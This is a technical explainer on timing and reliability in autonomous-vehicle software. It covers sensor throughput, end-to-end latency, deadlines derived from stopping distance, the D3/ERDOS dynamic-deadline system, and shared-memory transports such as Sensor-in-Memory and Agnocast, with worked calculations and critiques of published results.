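# Real-time reliability in self-driving software: deadlines, sensor throughput and fault recovery

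## How a self-driving computer turns sensor data into steering and braking

In a self-driving vehicle, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves and also measures speed) record the surroundings many times a second, and programs turn those recordings into commands for the wheels. The car keeps moving while the programs run, so its software is a real-time system, meaning that its results must be correct and arrive by a deadline. The car must also stay safe when a program crashes or a computer fails.

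### From the camera to the brakes

Most published designs divide the work into five parts: perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes hundreds of smaller components within those five, running on several machines at once. To see what each part does, suppose a car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian steps off the curb just as one of the car's cameras takes a picture.

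A camera outputs raw brightness values. Dedicated circuitry turns them into a color image and reduces noise before any program looks for pedestrians. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built its own chip for this step. According to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip works only a few hundred image lines behind the camera's read-out, so it processes the top of the picture while the bottom is still coming in.

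A rotating lidar that turns ten times a second takes a tenth of a second to complete a sweep, and at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m in that time. Software has to correct for that motion, or a straight wall appears bent. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset they recorded in three German cities with a robotaxi-style set of sensors. They found that ten position estimates a second were too few for the correction, because the estimates missed the car's quick pitching and rolling, so they used motion-sensor readings at 50 a second instead.

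Perception then matches the image with the sweep, and its neural networks detect pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights, signs and lanes. A tracker links the new detection of the pedestrian to those in earlier frames to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction. Localization works out where the car is. Prediction uses both results to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Gog and colleagues describe planning in two steps. A route planner lays out coarse waypoints to the destination, and a trajectory planner refines them into a path that avoids collisions and keeps the ride comfortable. In this example, the planned path has the car slow down before it reaches the pedestrian. Control converts the path into steering and braking commands.

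End-to-end latency is the time from the sensor capturing the pedestrian to the brakes receiving the resulting command. Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, who build racing software at the Technical University of Munich, point out in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it includes the time data spend travelling between programs as well as the time the programs run. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) calls much the same thing "pixels-to-actuation" latency and reports a significant reduction, without giving a number.

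Some newer systems replace most of the five parts with a single learned model that turns sensor data directly into a trajectory. Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested seven such models on their recordings. One network then handles perception, prediction and planning, so engineers lose convenient places to measure a delay or replace a slow part. These systems still have sensors, a controller and a limit on the total time.

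### How much data the sensors send

*How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars* (2026) gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras and 10 to 20 updates a second for lidar and radar. Sensors on research cars often run at or below the low end of those ranges. The test car in *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (2026) has a lidar that runs at 10 Hz (ten times a second), though its radars run at about 18 Hz and its wheel-speed and steering readings come at 50 Hz. Sensors running at different rates rarely take readings at the same instant, so any program that combines the readings has to choose which ones to pair.

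Manufacturers also disagree about which sensors a car needs. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its sixth-generation system, while Tesla, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), uses 8 to 11 cameras and no lidar.

Gog and colleagues put the total at about 1 GB/s. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 8 gigabits a second, which is the same amount in other units, but the two papers share three authors, so this is hardly an independent measurement. The figure now looks low for a well-equipped car. The nine cameras that Schwarzkopf and colleagues mounted produce 72.5 million pixels per frame, ten times a second. That is 725 MB/s at one byte per pixel, and nearly 2.2 GB/s at three bytes, the usual size of an uncompressed color pixel. Their seven lidars add some nine million points a second, or roughly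 145 MB/s if each point takes 16 bytes, so the cameras account for most of the load.

Such totals depend heavily on where along the path the data is measured. According to NVIDIA, which sells computers for cars, one raw frame from a long-range radar takes up 6 MB, but only 0.064 MB once the radar has reduced it to a list of detected points. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) estimates that six cameras, a lidar and a radar need only 50 to 200 megabits a second after compression for upload, which is 25 MB/s at most. Much the same car can therefore produce 1 GB/s of sensor data before compression and 25 MB/s after.

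### Nodes, callbacks and middleware

Engineers build this software out of many separate programs, called nodes. Each node contains one or more callbacks, which are functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. A message contains data, such as a list of detected objects, and usually a timestamp. Nodes publish messages on named channels called topics, and other nodes subscribe to the topics they need. A software layer called middleware carries the messages.

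The racing software of Sagmeister and colleagues consists of 52 nodes, most of them small, each with a single task. The team can replace one algorithm without touching the others, but the software has more messages to deliver. Time stamps from different computers can disagree, because their clocks drift apart and the middleware does not correct them. In *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research*, Marques de Araujo, Mounier and colleagues (2026) set one computer's clock by satellite time and synchronized the others to it over the local network, which can keep clocks within about a millisecond of each other.

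Robotaxi companies publish little of their code, so most timing studies use one of two open stacks, Autoware or Apollo. Autoware runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is middleware that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, runs on Baidu's own middleware, Cyber RT. Gog and colleagues note that both ROS and Cyber RT start a computation when its input arrives and have no built-in way to enforce a deadline. If the input is late, the steps that depend on it also start late. In ROS 2, a component called the executor chooses which waiting callback runs next, and that choice adds further delays.

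### One Autoware configuration

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) shows the main callbacks of one Autoware configuration as a graph. Other configurations differ, but this one gives a concrete example.

Several lidars, a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial measurement unit (which senses acceleration and rotation) feed two parallel chains. The localization chain has a 20 ms deadline. One of its nodes estimates position by matching the latest lidar sweep to a stored map, and a second combines that position with the motion readings. The perception chain runs on a 100 ms timer, partly on a graphics processor (GPU). It labels lidar points with what the camera shows in the same direction, detects objects and tracks them. Both chains feed the planning stage. Its output goes to the control stage, which runs on a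 30 ms timer and commands the actuators that move the brakes and steering. Copies of some nodes, on the same computer and on a second one, stand by for a minimal-risk maneuver, here an automatic emergency stop.

A callback in this graph starts when its timer fires, when a message arrives on one topic, or when matching messages have arrived on several topics. On some connections, new data don't start the receiving callback. They wait in a queue, or wherever the middleware stored them, until the callback next runs for another reason.

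Timers alone can add a long delay. If the data showing the pedestrian reach perception's timer-driven step 1 ms after its timer fires, they wait another 99 ms. The car travels almost 1.4 m in that time, even if no processor is overloaded and every program works correctly. Control runs about 33 times a second, so three or four successive commands use the same list of detected objects. Adding up the nodes' running times doesn't give the end-to-end latency. Yano and Azumi stress that this latency needs its own limit even when every node meets its deadline.

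### Latency and throughput

Throughput is the number of frames a component can process per second. A pipeline can have enough throughput to keep up with its sensor and still react slowly. If a pipeline has five 100 ms steps that work on successive frames at the same time, like an assembly line, it produces a result every 100 ms. That is fast enough to process every sweep from a 10 Hz lidar. But each result is based on a measurement taken half a second earlier, and at 50 km/h the car travels 6.9 m in that time.

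More hardware does not necessarily make the results fresher. A second copy of the whole pipeline, working on alternate frames from a faster sensor, would deliver twenty results a second, but each would still be half a second old. A single program that needs 150 ms per frame and handles one frame at a time gives much fresher results, but it finishes fewer than seven frames a second, so it could not keep up with the same 10 Hz lidar.

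Chip designers face the same choice between throughput and delay. Data centers commonly process many inputs together in a batch, which raises throughput but makes the first input wait for the rest to arrive. ServeTheHome reports that Waymo designed its sensor chip for small batches and judges it by the time from the first pixel going in to the encoded result coming out.

### Fault, error and failure

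Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a programming mistake or a bit that flips in memory. An error is a wrong internal state. A failure is service that is wrong, late or missing as seen from outside the system. A fault may have no effect for years. For example, a mistake in code that runs only in tunnels is harmless until the car enters one.

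An incident that Sagmeister and colleagues recorded on the Formula 1 track in Abu Dhabi involved a fault, an error and a failure. The program that reads their race car's satellite receiver and motion sensors crashed. The cause of the crash, which they do not give, was the fault. The node that estimates the car's position then had no valid data, which was an error, and it stopped publishing, which was a failure. The missing position was in turn a fault for the controller, so it stopped sending commands too, and the car braked hard in a straight line.

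The same recording shows a timing failure. A supervising program, which runs every 20 ms, had to order the emergency braking. A mistake in its code made it take two cycles, so the order was correct but late. Sagmeister and colleagues conclude that without the mistake the brakes could have come on about 20 ms after the first node failed. At 75 m/s, the speed for which they design the software, the car covers another 1.5 m of track with each additional 20 ms.

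A late result counts as a failure because a driving command is only correct for a particular state of the road. A command to stop before a crossing is useful when the car is 20 m away but useless at 5 m, even if the computation was flawless. Yano and Azumi therefore require three things besides a correct answer from every node. The sensor data must be recent enough, the readings that the software combines must come from nearly the same moment, and the command must arrive while it still makes physical sense for the moving vehicle.

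Schafhalter and colleagues write the idea as a formula. If a model has accuracy $A$, takes time $T$ and must finish within $t$, its usefulness is

$$U = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } T \le t \\ 0 & \text{if } T > t \end{cases}$$

so an excellent answer one millisecond late is worth nothing. This is harsher than physics, since braking slightly late still beats not braking. As a rule for choosing between models it does have the merit that no amount of accuracy can buy back a missed deadline. Yano and Azumi doubt that anyone can rule such misses out altogether, because running times on modern processors vary with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running. How much a miss matters depends on the value of $t$, and that changes with the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian.

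## How speed and distance set a deadline

A car that has to stop for a pedestrian covers some distance before its brakes take hold and more while they slow it. If it travels at speed $v$, begins braking after a time $t$ and then slows at a constant rate $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Solving for $t$ gives the longest delay that still lets the car stop within a distance $d$:

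$$t = \frac{d - v^2/(2a)}{v}$$

A car travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) needs 22.9 m to stop if its brakes slow it at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop before an obstacle 40 m ahead, it must start braking within the first 17.1 m, which it covers in 0.96 s. Sensing, computing and actuation must all fit into that time.

The allowance shrinks quickly as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the car covers the remaining distance faster. With the same obstacle and brakes, the allowance is 1.9 s at 50 km/h and 0.2 s at 80 km/h. Above about 85 km/h, the braking distance exceeds 40 m, so the car cannot stop in time however fast its computer is.

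The 0.96 s result is just as sensitive to the assumed braking. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian safety, uses the 7.72 m/s² figure from the European crash-test program Euro NCAP. That value would raise the result to 1.08 s. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) uses a more cautious 4.9 m/s², which would cut it to 0.41 s.

The software has only part of this time for computation. The 0.96 s limit on reaction time starts when the obstacle comes into view, so it includes the wait for the next camera frame or lidar sweep. Software often confirms an object over several frames before it brakes, and *CarlaNCAP* requires three in a row to avoid false alarms. With a 10 Hz sensor, the third frame can come 0.3 s after the pedestrian appears, and the computer still has to process it. The brakes then need time to build up force.

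Some driving tasks fail at much shorter delays than those that still leave room to stop. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) start from the same stopping formula, then add delay to a neural network that steers and brakes using one camera in CARLA, a driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 11 of 12 drives. Collisions jumped at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car completed at most one drive. Steering is a likely reason, since a late steering command is meant for a position the car has already left. The 150 ms threshold is specific to this setup, though, because Weng and Yun also made commands less frequent in the tests with longer delays.

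### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Real-time engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. The system must never miss a hard deadline, because a single miss can be a disaster. With a firm deadline, a late result is worthless, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. With a soft deadline, a late result loses its value gradually. The usefulness formula of Schafhalter and colleagues describes a firm deadline, because its value drops to zero once time runs out.

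Braking for an obstacle doesn't fit any of these categories exactly. If the car starts braking $\delta$ seconds too late, it hits the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2av\delta}$. In the 40 mph example, starting 10 ms late means an impact at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and starting 100 ms late means an impact at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. The harm increases with the delay, as with a soft deadline, but it rises so steeply at first that engineers have good reason to treat the deadline as hard.

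Other tasks in the same car can run late without much harm. Gog and colleagues found that a trajectory planner swerved with less sideways jerk when it had more time to compute, so stopping it early gives the passengers a rougher ride. A missed detection in one camera frame may not matter if the next frame arrives 33 ms later and the pedestrian is still far away.

Yano and Azumi expect the driving stack to miss deadlines occasionally, so they ask for the strictest timing guarantee on the automatic emergency stop that takes over afterwards. That function has to run on time when the rest of the software is failing.

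### Dividing the time among components

The stopping formula limits the total time from sensor to brakes, and engineers then give each component a share of that time. Suppose they divide 400 ms into 200 ms for perception, 80 ms each for prediction and planning, and 40 ms for control. If perception takes 230 ms and planning finishes 30 ms early, the command is still on time even though perception missed its deadline. The command can also be late even though every component meets its deadline, if messages wait too long between components.

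Yano and Azumi describe this mismatch as an open problem. ROS 2 schedules callbacks, but the limit that matters for safety applies to the cause-effect chain, and it isn't obvious whether the deadline should be assigned to the callbacks or to the chain.

Many designs fix the total time budget in advance. *Can the Cloud Drive?* uses two budgets, about 100 ms for reactive decisions and 300 ms for deliberative ones. A car at 17.9 m/s travels 3.6 m in the 200 ms between them. A fixed budget has to be short enough for the most urgent scene it covers, so in every calmer scene the software stops computing earlier than it needs to.

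### A fast detector or an accurate one

Gog and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that the deadline should change as the car drives. The idea had precedents, including a 2018 paper they cite by Chwa, Shin, Baek and Lee on scheduling that takes the system's physical state into account. Kalra (2024) points out in *Programming Abstractions & Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* that aircraft computers also switch between modes for takeoff, cruising and landing, although pilots trigger those changes. Gog and colleagues claim that their use of a central policy to work out the deadline for the whole pipeline and for each component is new. They call their design D3, for dynamic deadline-driven execution.

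Their main example uses a replica of a pedestrian that moves out in front of their own test car, and two neural networks for detecting it. The fast network sees the pedestrian at 40 m and the accurate one at 72 m. Kalra, a co-author of D3, gives the resulting stopping distances in his dissertation, along with those for a network in between and for a human driver:

| Speed | Fast detector | Middle detector | Accurate detector | Human driver |
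|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 7.66 m | 8.71 m | 11.14 m | 24.65 m |
| 12 m/s | 21.89 m | 23.69 m | 27.87 m | 51.02 m |
| 17 m/s | 43.43 m | 45.98 m | 51.89 m | 84.69 m |

At 7 m/s, the accurate detector adds 3.48 m to the stopping distance in the table, which implies an extra delay of 0.50 s (3.48 m ÷ 7 m/s). The other two speeds give the same delay. Gog and colleagues list run times of 20 ms and 262 ms for the two networks, a difference of only 0.24 s, so the distances must include some delay beyond a single run.

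At 17 m/s, the car needs 43.43 m to stop with the fast detector, which has a range of only 40 m. It needs about 52 m with the slower, more accurate detector, which has a range of 72 m. The slower detector is therefore the safer choice. It takes half a second longer, but the car needs 1.9 s to cover the additional 32 m of range.

The advantage disappears when a pedestrian steps out close to the car, since both networks can then detect the pedestrian immediately. Gog and colleagues write that a car at 7 m/s must use the fast detector if this happens 12 m away, and Kalra repeats the claim. But by Gog and colleagues' own figures, the car stops in 11.14 m with the accurate detector, so it doesn't need the fast one at 12 m. It needs the fast detector only if the pedestrian is between 7.66 m and 11.14 m away. If the pedestrian is closer than 7.66 m, the car hits them with either detector unless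 it can swerve.

The distances also imply gentle braking, at about 3.4 m/s². At 7 m/s², the car would stop from 17 m/s in about 22 m with the fast detector, well within that detector's range. It would need the accurate detector only above about 23 m/s, compared with about 16 m/s under gentler braking. The best detector for a given speed therefore depends partly on how hard the car may brake.

Gog and colleagues have broader evidence that no one detector is always best. They cut 12 recorded drives into two-second pieces and looked for the most accurate detector in each, after allowing for run time. The best detector changed between drives and within single drives.

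### How D3 sets and enforces a deadline

In D3, a program called the deadline policy computes an end-to-end deadline from information such as the car's speed and the distance to obstacles. It then divides the time among the components, which D3 calls operators, using measurements of how long each available version of a component takes and how accurate it is.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck and the policy cuts the end-to-end deadline from 400 ms to 200 ms, which also shrinks the detector's share of that time. ERDOS, the open-source system that Gog and colleagues built to run D3, then picks the most accurate detector that normally finishes within the new share. An operator can also run a fast version and an accurate version side by side, and use the fast result if the accurate one isn't ready in time. Planners can use an anytime algorithm, which finds a rough path early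 and improves it until time runs out.

These measures can still fail, because run times vary. ERDOS treats a missed deadline as an exception, the programming term for an event that interrupts normal work and starts code written for that case. The exception code might send out the planner's previous path, shifted to match the car's current position. The interrupted computation can stop, or it can continue in the background so that its better result is available for the next cycle.

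An operator can release a rough result early so that later operators can start work. ERDOS labels each output with its time and accuracy, so the controller can begin with a rough path and switch when a finer one arrives. ERDOS also notifies later operators when an earlier one misses its deadline. They can then start with incomplete input, or wait for the late input and run a faster version of their own computation.

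Gog and colleagues give the example of a planner that needs data on both obstacles and traffic lights. If the traffic-light data are more than 30 ms late, ERDOS starts the planner with the obstacle data alone. The resulting path avoids the obstacles but doesn't account for a red light, so a complete plan has to replace it before the car reaches the junction.

The system also reports the missed deadline to the policy, which can change the deadlines for operators that haven't run yet and for later cycles. After several misses, the policy can trigger a simple backup maneuver, such as braking or pulling over. The policy has a fixed deadline because every operator depends on its output. If it misses that deadline, the car goes straight to the backup maneuver.

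These mechanisms add little delay. The policy mechanism raised the median response time by 0.9 ms, and the exception code started about 0.1 ms after a miss. Over a 50 km simulated drive, the software missed 0.6% of its end-to-end deadlines without the exception code and none with it. The miss rate measures only punctuality, since an old path resent in time counts as a deadline met.

### Collisions in 50 km of simulated driving

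To test whether changing deadlines makes driving safer, Gog and colleagues wrote driving software called Pylot and ran it through 50 km of deliberately difficult traffic in the CARLA simulator. Their policy estimated the car's reaction time as the time to receive eight sensor readings plus the current end-to-end run time. It calculated the stopping distance from this estimate and shortened the deadline when the car would end up close to another road user. To save simulation time, they let only the detector change in response to the deadline.

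The car had 78 collisions with periodic execution, where each component runs at a fixed interval that allows for its worst-case execution time. It had 25 with D3, which is the reported 68% reduction. All versions ran on ERDOS, so the difference isn't due to faster messaging.

But most of the improvement had little to do with changing deadlines. Software that started each component when its input arrived had 36 collisions, and D3 with the best fixed deadline had 34. D3 with changing deadlines had nine fewer than that, a 26% reduction. If collisions were independent chance events, two equally safe systems would differ by nine or more about one time in four. The 50 km drive is therefore much stronger evidence against using worst-case periods than it is for adjusting deadlines to the scene.

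Two staged scenes give stronger evidence for changing deadlines. In one, a person stepped out from behind a truck, too close for the car to stop, so it had to swerve. At 12 m/s, a fixed deadline of 200 ms was the only one of the five tested that prevented a collision. Slower settings reacted too late, and the 125 ms setting used a detector so weak that it didn't detect the person until the car was 12 m away. In the other scene, the car had to stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam, and the slow, accurate settings did better. D3 avoided both collisions. When the car approached the truck at 13 m/s, however, every setting hit the person, with an impact speed of 8.7 m/s for D3 and 7.4 m/s for the best fixed deadline.

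### The case for fixed periods

Engineers can prove that a fixed schedule works before the car ever drives. Suppose that several programs share one processor, can interrupt one another, and must each finish before their next run is due. If program $i$ runs for at most $C_i$ in every period $T_i$, and the processor always works on the program with the nearest deadline, every program finishes on time as long as

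$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i} \le 1$$

If a detector needs at most 60 ms in every 100 ms, a planner 20 ms in every 100 ms and a controller 5 ms in every 30 ms, together they need at most 97% of the available processing time, so they fit. This holds for every scene, provided the three running times are upper bounds.

Gog and colleagues reply that such worst-case bounds waste most of the computer's capacity. Trackers take longer when there are more road users to follow, and predictors take longer when they must look further ahead. GPUs add further variation. In recordings from Baidu's Apollo cars, the 99th-percentile response time for traffic-light perception was 3.3 times the mean. A schedule that reserves that much time leaves about 70% of it unused on average, and the true worst case is even longer. A more accurate network could use the spare time.

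Yano and Azumi agree that a single worst-case figure is too pessimistic, but they warn that engineers who take the longest measured time and add a margin can still underestimate the true worst case. The proof then depends on an uncertain estimate.

D3 has no comparable proof. Its exception code ensures that there is some output, but whether a shifted old path is safe depends on what has changed on the road since the planner computed it. A compromise is to define a few modes, such as one per range of speeds, and prove a fixed schedule for each. Gog and colleagues object that engineers must then analyze every mode and every switch between modes. With three or four modes, that analysis seems worth doing to get a guarantee.

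### Deadlines and frame rates that follow the scene

Hsiao and colleagues, at Harvard and NVIDIA, used the stopping calculation to find a minimum frame rate for each camera. Their model, Zhuyi, uses the predicted path of every nearby road user to find the longest processing delay that avoids a collision. The most urgent object in a camera's view determines that camera's minimum rate.

Their margins greatly reduce the time available. Zhuyi allows the car only 90% of the gap, so the obstacle 40 m ahead has to count as 36 m. Braking from 17.9 m/s at 4.9 m/s² takes 32.7 m of that, and the car covers the remaining 3.3 m in 0.18 s. The model writes the reaction time as

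$$t_r = l + K(l - l_0)$$

where $l$ is the tolerable delay per frame, $l_0$ is the current delay and $K = 5$ is the number of frames needed to confirm an object. If the current delay is 33 ms, $l$ comes to about 59 ms, or 17 frames a second. The obstacle that seemed to leave almost a second now requires a new result every 59 ms.

Even so, Hsiao and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driving software avoided collisions in their nine simulated scenarios while processing at most 36% of the frames from cameras running at 30 frames a second. They suggest using Zhuyi on the road to warn when a camera falls below its minimum rate and to shift computing time from quiet cameras to busy ones.

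The tolerable delay also depends on the type of maneuver. *LAVQA* (2025) studies cars that share decisions with a person and measures how late they detect a growing risk of collision. In a merging scene with a delay of 400 ms, the system still detected the high risk, though late. In a right turn, a delay of 300 ms or more prevented it from detecting the high risk before the collision.

Recent systems more often adjust how much they compute to suit the scene than calculate a deadline from it. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, cut a 30-frame-a-second video to five frames a second and checked which objects a detector then lost. It lost objects mainly in two stretches, one where the car steered sharply and one where pedestrians walked close by. Their system therefore uses the traffic situation and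 how much the picture has changed to choose which frames and which parts of the image to process.

Weng and Yun vary the image resolution. They criticize D3 for keeping several networks in memory, and instead use a single network that accepts two image sizes. It runs on the smaller images until the car is within 5 m of a traffic light, then switches to full size. This cut red-light violations to 15, from 42 when using the smaller images throughout. The simulator supplied the locations of the lights to the network, which a map could do in a real car.

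Others use broader measures of difficulty. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) sorts scenes into four levels and sets the perception effort accordingly. *SAGE-Drive* (2026) reviews several driving models that spend more time reasoning when the scene is complex or dangerous. Such rules can conflict with the stopping formula, because a dangerous scene often leaves less time for computation.

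*SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the deadline fixed and responds to the load on the processor. After each run of a large driving model, the program compares the run time with the time the same setting takes on an idle machine. It then chooses the best setting that it predicts will finish on time in the next run. With a deadline of 130 ms, this raised the driving score from 63.0 to 76.7, counting only results that arrived on time. The deadline doesn't change with the car's speed, so this method could work alongside a policy like D3's, which would set the deadline.

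D3 and many of these later systems assume that more computation is worthwhile whenever there is time for it. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Hoang and Ho, 2026) tested this by running the same detectors at low and high resolution and comparing the resulting driving decisions. In one set of 3,376 frames, the higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273. Across the paper's datasets and planners, 34 to 62% of the changes made the decision worse. In one frame, the higher resolution let the software detect a bus outside the car's path, but the software got the bus's position wrong and braked hard.

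An ideal selector, which knew in advance where high resolution would help, removed 31% of the braking error while using high resolution on at most one frame in five. Using it on every frame brought no reliable improvement. Hoang and Ho did not count the harm caused by delay, so these results apply even when the slower detector finishes well before its deadline.

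## Keeping up with the sensor streams

A 10 Hz lidar delivers a new sweep every 100 ms, whether or not the software has finished with the last one. The software keeps up only if its average processing time per frame is no longer than the interval between frames. Otherwise it must process several frames in parallel or drop some of them. In a pipeline whose steps work on successive frames at the same time, every step must meet this condition, so the slowest step sets the limit.

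### A 10 Hz lidar and 120 ms of processing

Suppose a program needs 120 ms for each sweep and keeps waiting sweeps in a queue of unlimited length. It falls another 20 ms behind with every sweep. If $C$ is the processing time and $P$ is the interval between sweeps, then the $n$th sweep after the first has reached an age of

$$C + n(C - P)$$

when its result comes out. After 50 sweeps, or five seconds of driving, a new sweep waits a full second before the program starts on it. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 m in that second. Results still come out at a steady 8.3 per second, and each is correct for its own sweep, so a monitor that only counted results would miss the problem.

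Limiting the queue's length stops the growth but doesn't make the results fresh. If the queue holds the ten newest sweeps and the program always takes the oldest of them, the age of the results settles between 1.02 and 1.12 s. While the program is too slow on average, a longer queue only adds delay.

The program can instead keep only the newest sweep and overwrite it whenever another arrives. It still produces 8.3 results a second and drops one sweep in six. If it starts exactly when a sweep arrives, the ages of its results cycle through 120, 140, 160, 180 and 200 ms. With other starting times, the ages can come close to 220 ms but never exceed it. The planner then uses each result until the next one arrives 120 ms later, so its data may be up to 340 ms old.

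Running two copies of the program on alternate sweeps restores the 10 Hz output but leaves the delay at 120 ms. Results can come out in the wrong order if one sweep takes more than 220 ms. A tracker is hard to split this way because it needs the result of each frame before it can process the next.

A program that is fast enough on average can still fall behind temporarily. Suppose sweeps arrive every 100 ms and the program normally processes each in 80 ms. If one sweep takes 300 ms, the next must wait 200 ms. The program then makes up 20 ms per sweep, so it takes a second to catch up. Sweeps that take longer to process also tend to come together, for example at a crowded junction.

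He, Chen and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a case very close to this example on a full-size test vehicle running Autoware with a 10 Hz lidar. Preparing a sweep and working out the car's position from it took 121.8 ms on average, which they convert to 8.2 results a second. Over ten-minute runs, the car produced only 7.5 a second. Varying processing times probably explain the gap, because when the program finishes a sweep early, it has to wait for the next one and can't use the spare time to make up for slower sweeps.

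### The cost of moving data

Only 34 of those 121.8 ms were computation. The other 88 ms went on getting data from one program to the next.

In ROS 2, a sensor driver first converts its reading into a standard message type. The middleware serializes the message, or packs it into one continuous string of bytes, and copies it to the receiving program. The middleware then unpacks the bytes there, and the program often converts the data again into the format its algorithms use. The message may also wait in a queue. A sweep from the test vehicle's lidar has 115,200 points, or about 1.8 MB at 16 bytes per point. The computer repeats much of this work for every program that needs the sweep.

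The whole pipeline, from the arrival of sensor data to a driving decision, took an average of 521.91 ms in measurements by He and colleagues. Communication between programs took 369.46 ms of that, or 71%.

Copying can't account for all of the communication delay. In the planning stage, communication took 112 of 119 ms, although lists of objects and planned paths are usually far smaller than lidar sweeps. *ROS 2 Agnocast* (Ishikawa-Aso and Kato, 2025) reports that relaying a 1 MB message through one extra program, which has to copy or serialize it again, added only 0.25 to 0.50 ms. Much of the planning delay was therefore probably spent waiting for the receiving callback to run, and a faster transport would not remove that wait.

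Engineers can avoid copying messages by putting several nodes into one process, where they share memory and pass each other only a message's address. But a crash in one node then brings down all the others in that process. Sharing memory between separate processes avoids most of the copying and still prevents a crash in one process from bringing down the others.

### Sensor-in-Memory

He and colleagues built a shared-memory transport called Sensor-in-Memory (SIM) for programs running on the same computer. Each sensor stream gets its own region of memory, which SIM creates once, large enough for the biggest frame the sensor can produce. Each region has a small header and two buffers. Frames stay in the format the algorithms use, so SIM needs no conversion or serialization.

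At any moment, one buffer holds the published frame and the other is free. An index in the header identifies the buffer to read. To publish a frame, the writer fills the free buffer, records the frame's length, number and timestamp, and then flips the index. The flip is atomic, so a reader sees either the old value or the new one. Because the writer flips the index last, the index never points to a half-written frame.

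A reader looks up the index and compares the frame number with that of the last frame it used. If the number is new, the reader copies the frame into its own memory. Neither the reader nor the writer waits for a lock. A slow reader misses the frames the writer has replaced, as in the newest-sweep policy above. He and colleagues rejected a longer ring of buffers because a queue would add delay.

The claim that a SIM reader can never get a mixture of two frames depends on an unstated condition. After flipping the index, the writer uses the old buffer for its next frame, so a reader still copying from that buffer has to finish first. With a 10 Hz lidar, the reader normally has most of 100 ms to make a copy that takes about a millisecond at most. If the operating system pauses the reader mid-copy for longer than the time available, the copy could contain parts of two frames. Checking the frame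 number again after copying would catch most such cases, as would SIM's optional checksum.

SIM still copies each frame twice, once in and once out. He and colleagues estimate the handoff time for a frame of $B$ bytes as

$$T = \frac{B}{W_w} + T_p + \frac{B}{W_r}$$

where $W_w$ and $W_r$ are the copying speeds of the writer and reader, and $T_p$ is the very short time needed to flip the index. At 5 GB/s each way, a 1.8 MB sweep would take about 0.7 ms.

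On a small NVIDIA Jetson computer, He and colleagues compared SIM with two ROS 2 transports, Fast DDS in its zero-copy mode and Zenoh. With one writer and one reader, a small lidar frame took an average of 0.23 ms with SIM, 0.69 ms with Fast DDS and 0.84 ms with Zenoh. Camera images took 0.25 ms with SIM, 3.4 ms with Fast DDS and 4.0 ms with Zenoh. With ten programs reading the same camera, the averages rose to 0.72, 7.2 and 10.5 ms. But SIM's readers have to keep checking the memory for new frames, which raised the load on the operating system's scheduler to 190% in the ten-reader camera test, compared with 111% for Fast DDS.

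On the full-size vehicle, replacing only the transport that fed localization cut the time for that chain to below 100 ms and raised its output from 7.5 to 9.5 Hz, close to the lidar's rate. This is direct evidence that data transport alone can determine whether a program keeps up with its sensor.

From the measured communication time of each connection, He and colleagues also project that using SIM throughout would cut the average perception-to-decision time from 521.91 to 290.26 ms. At 40 mph, this would shorten the car's stopping distance by 4.14 m. The 521.91 ms may be about 31 ms too high, because it is the sum of all four stages and Autoware runs localization and perception in parallel. The saving would also be smaller than projected if much of the communication time is spent waiting for callbacks.

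### Agnocast and iceoryx

True zero-copy transport avoids even the two copies that SIM makes. The sender builds its message in memory that the receivers can also read, and sends them only its address.

The open-source transport iceoryx does this only for messages of fixed size, because it needs the message size in advance to set aside memory. Most ROS 2 messages vary in size. A lidar returns a different number of points on each sweep, and programs store them in arrays that can grow and move in memory while being filled. When Ishikawa-Aso and Kato sent such messages through iceoryx, it fell back on serialization and was slower than ordinary ROS 2 communication.

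Agnocast handles these messages too. It intercepts a program's requests for memory and redirects them to a shared region. Receiving programs can only read this region, and they see it at the same addresses as the sender. An address stored inside a message therefore leads to the right data in every program, and growing arrays work as usual. A module in the operating system's kernel tracks which programs are still reading each message, so that the sender doesn't free the memory too early. If a program crashes, the module removes that program's entries.

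Ishikawa-Aso and Kato tried Agnocast on a single connection in Autoware, the one that carries the largest lidar's data to the node that merges data from all the lidars. The preprocessing chain's average response time fell from 64.5 to 54.5 ms, and its maximum fell from 99.5 to 74.3 ms. Sweeps are 100 ms apart, so the slowest run had used nearly all the time between them, while the slowest run with Agnocast left about a quarter of it free.

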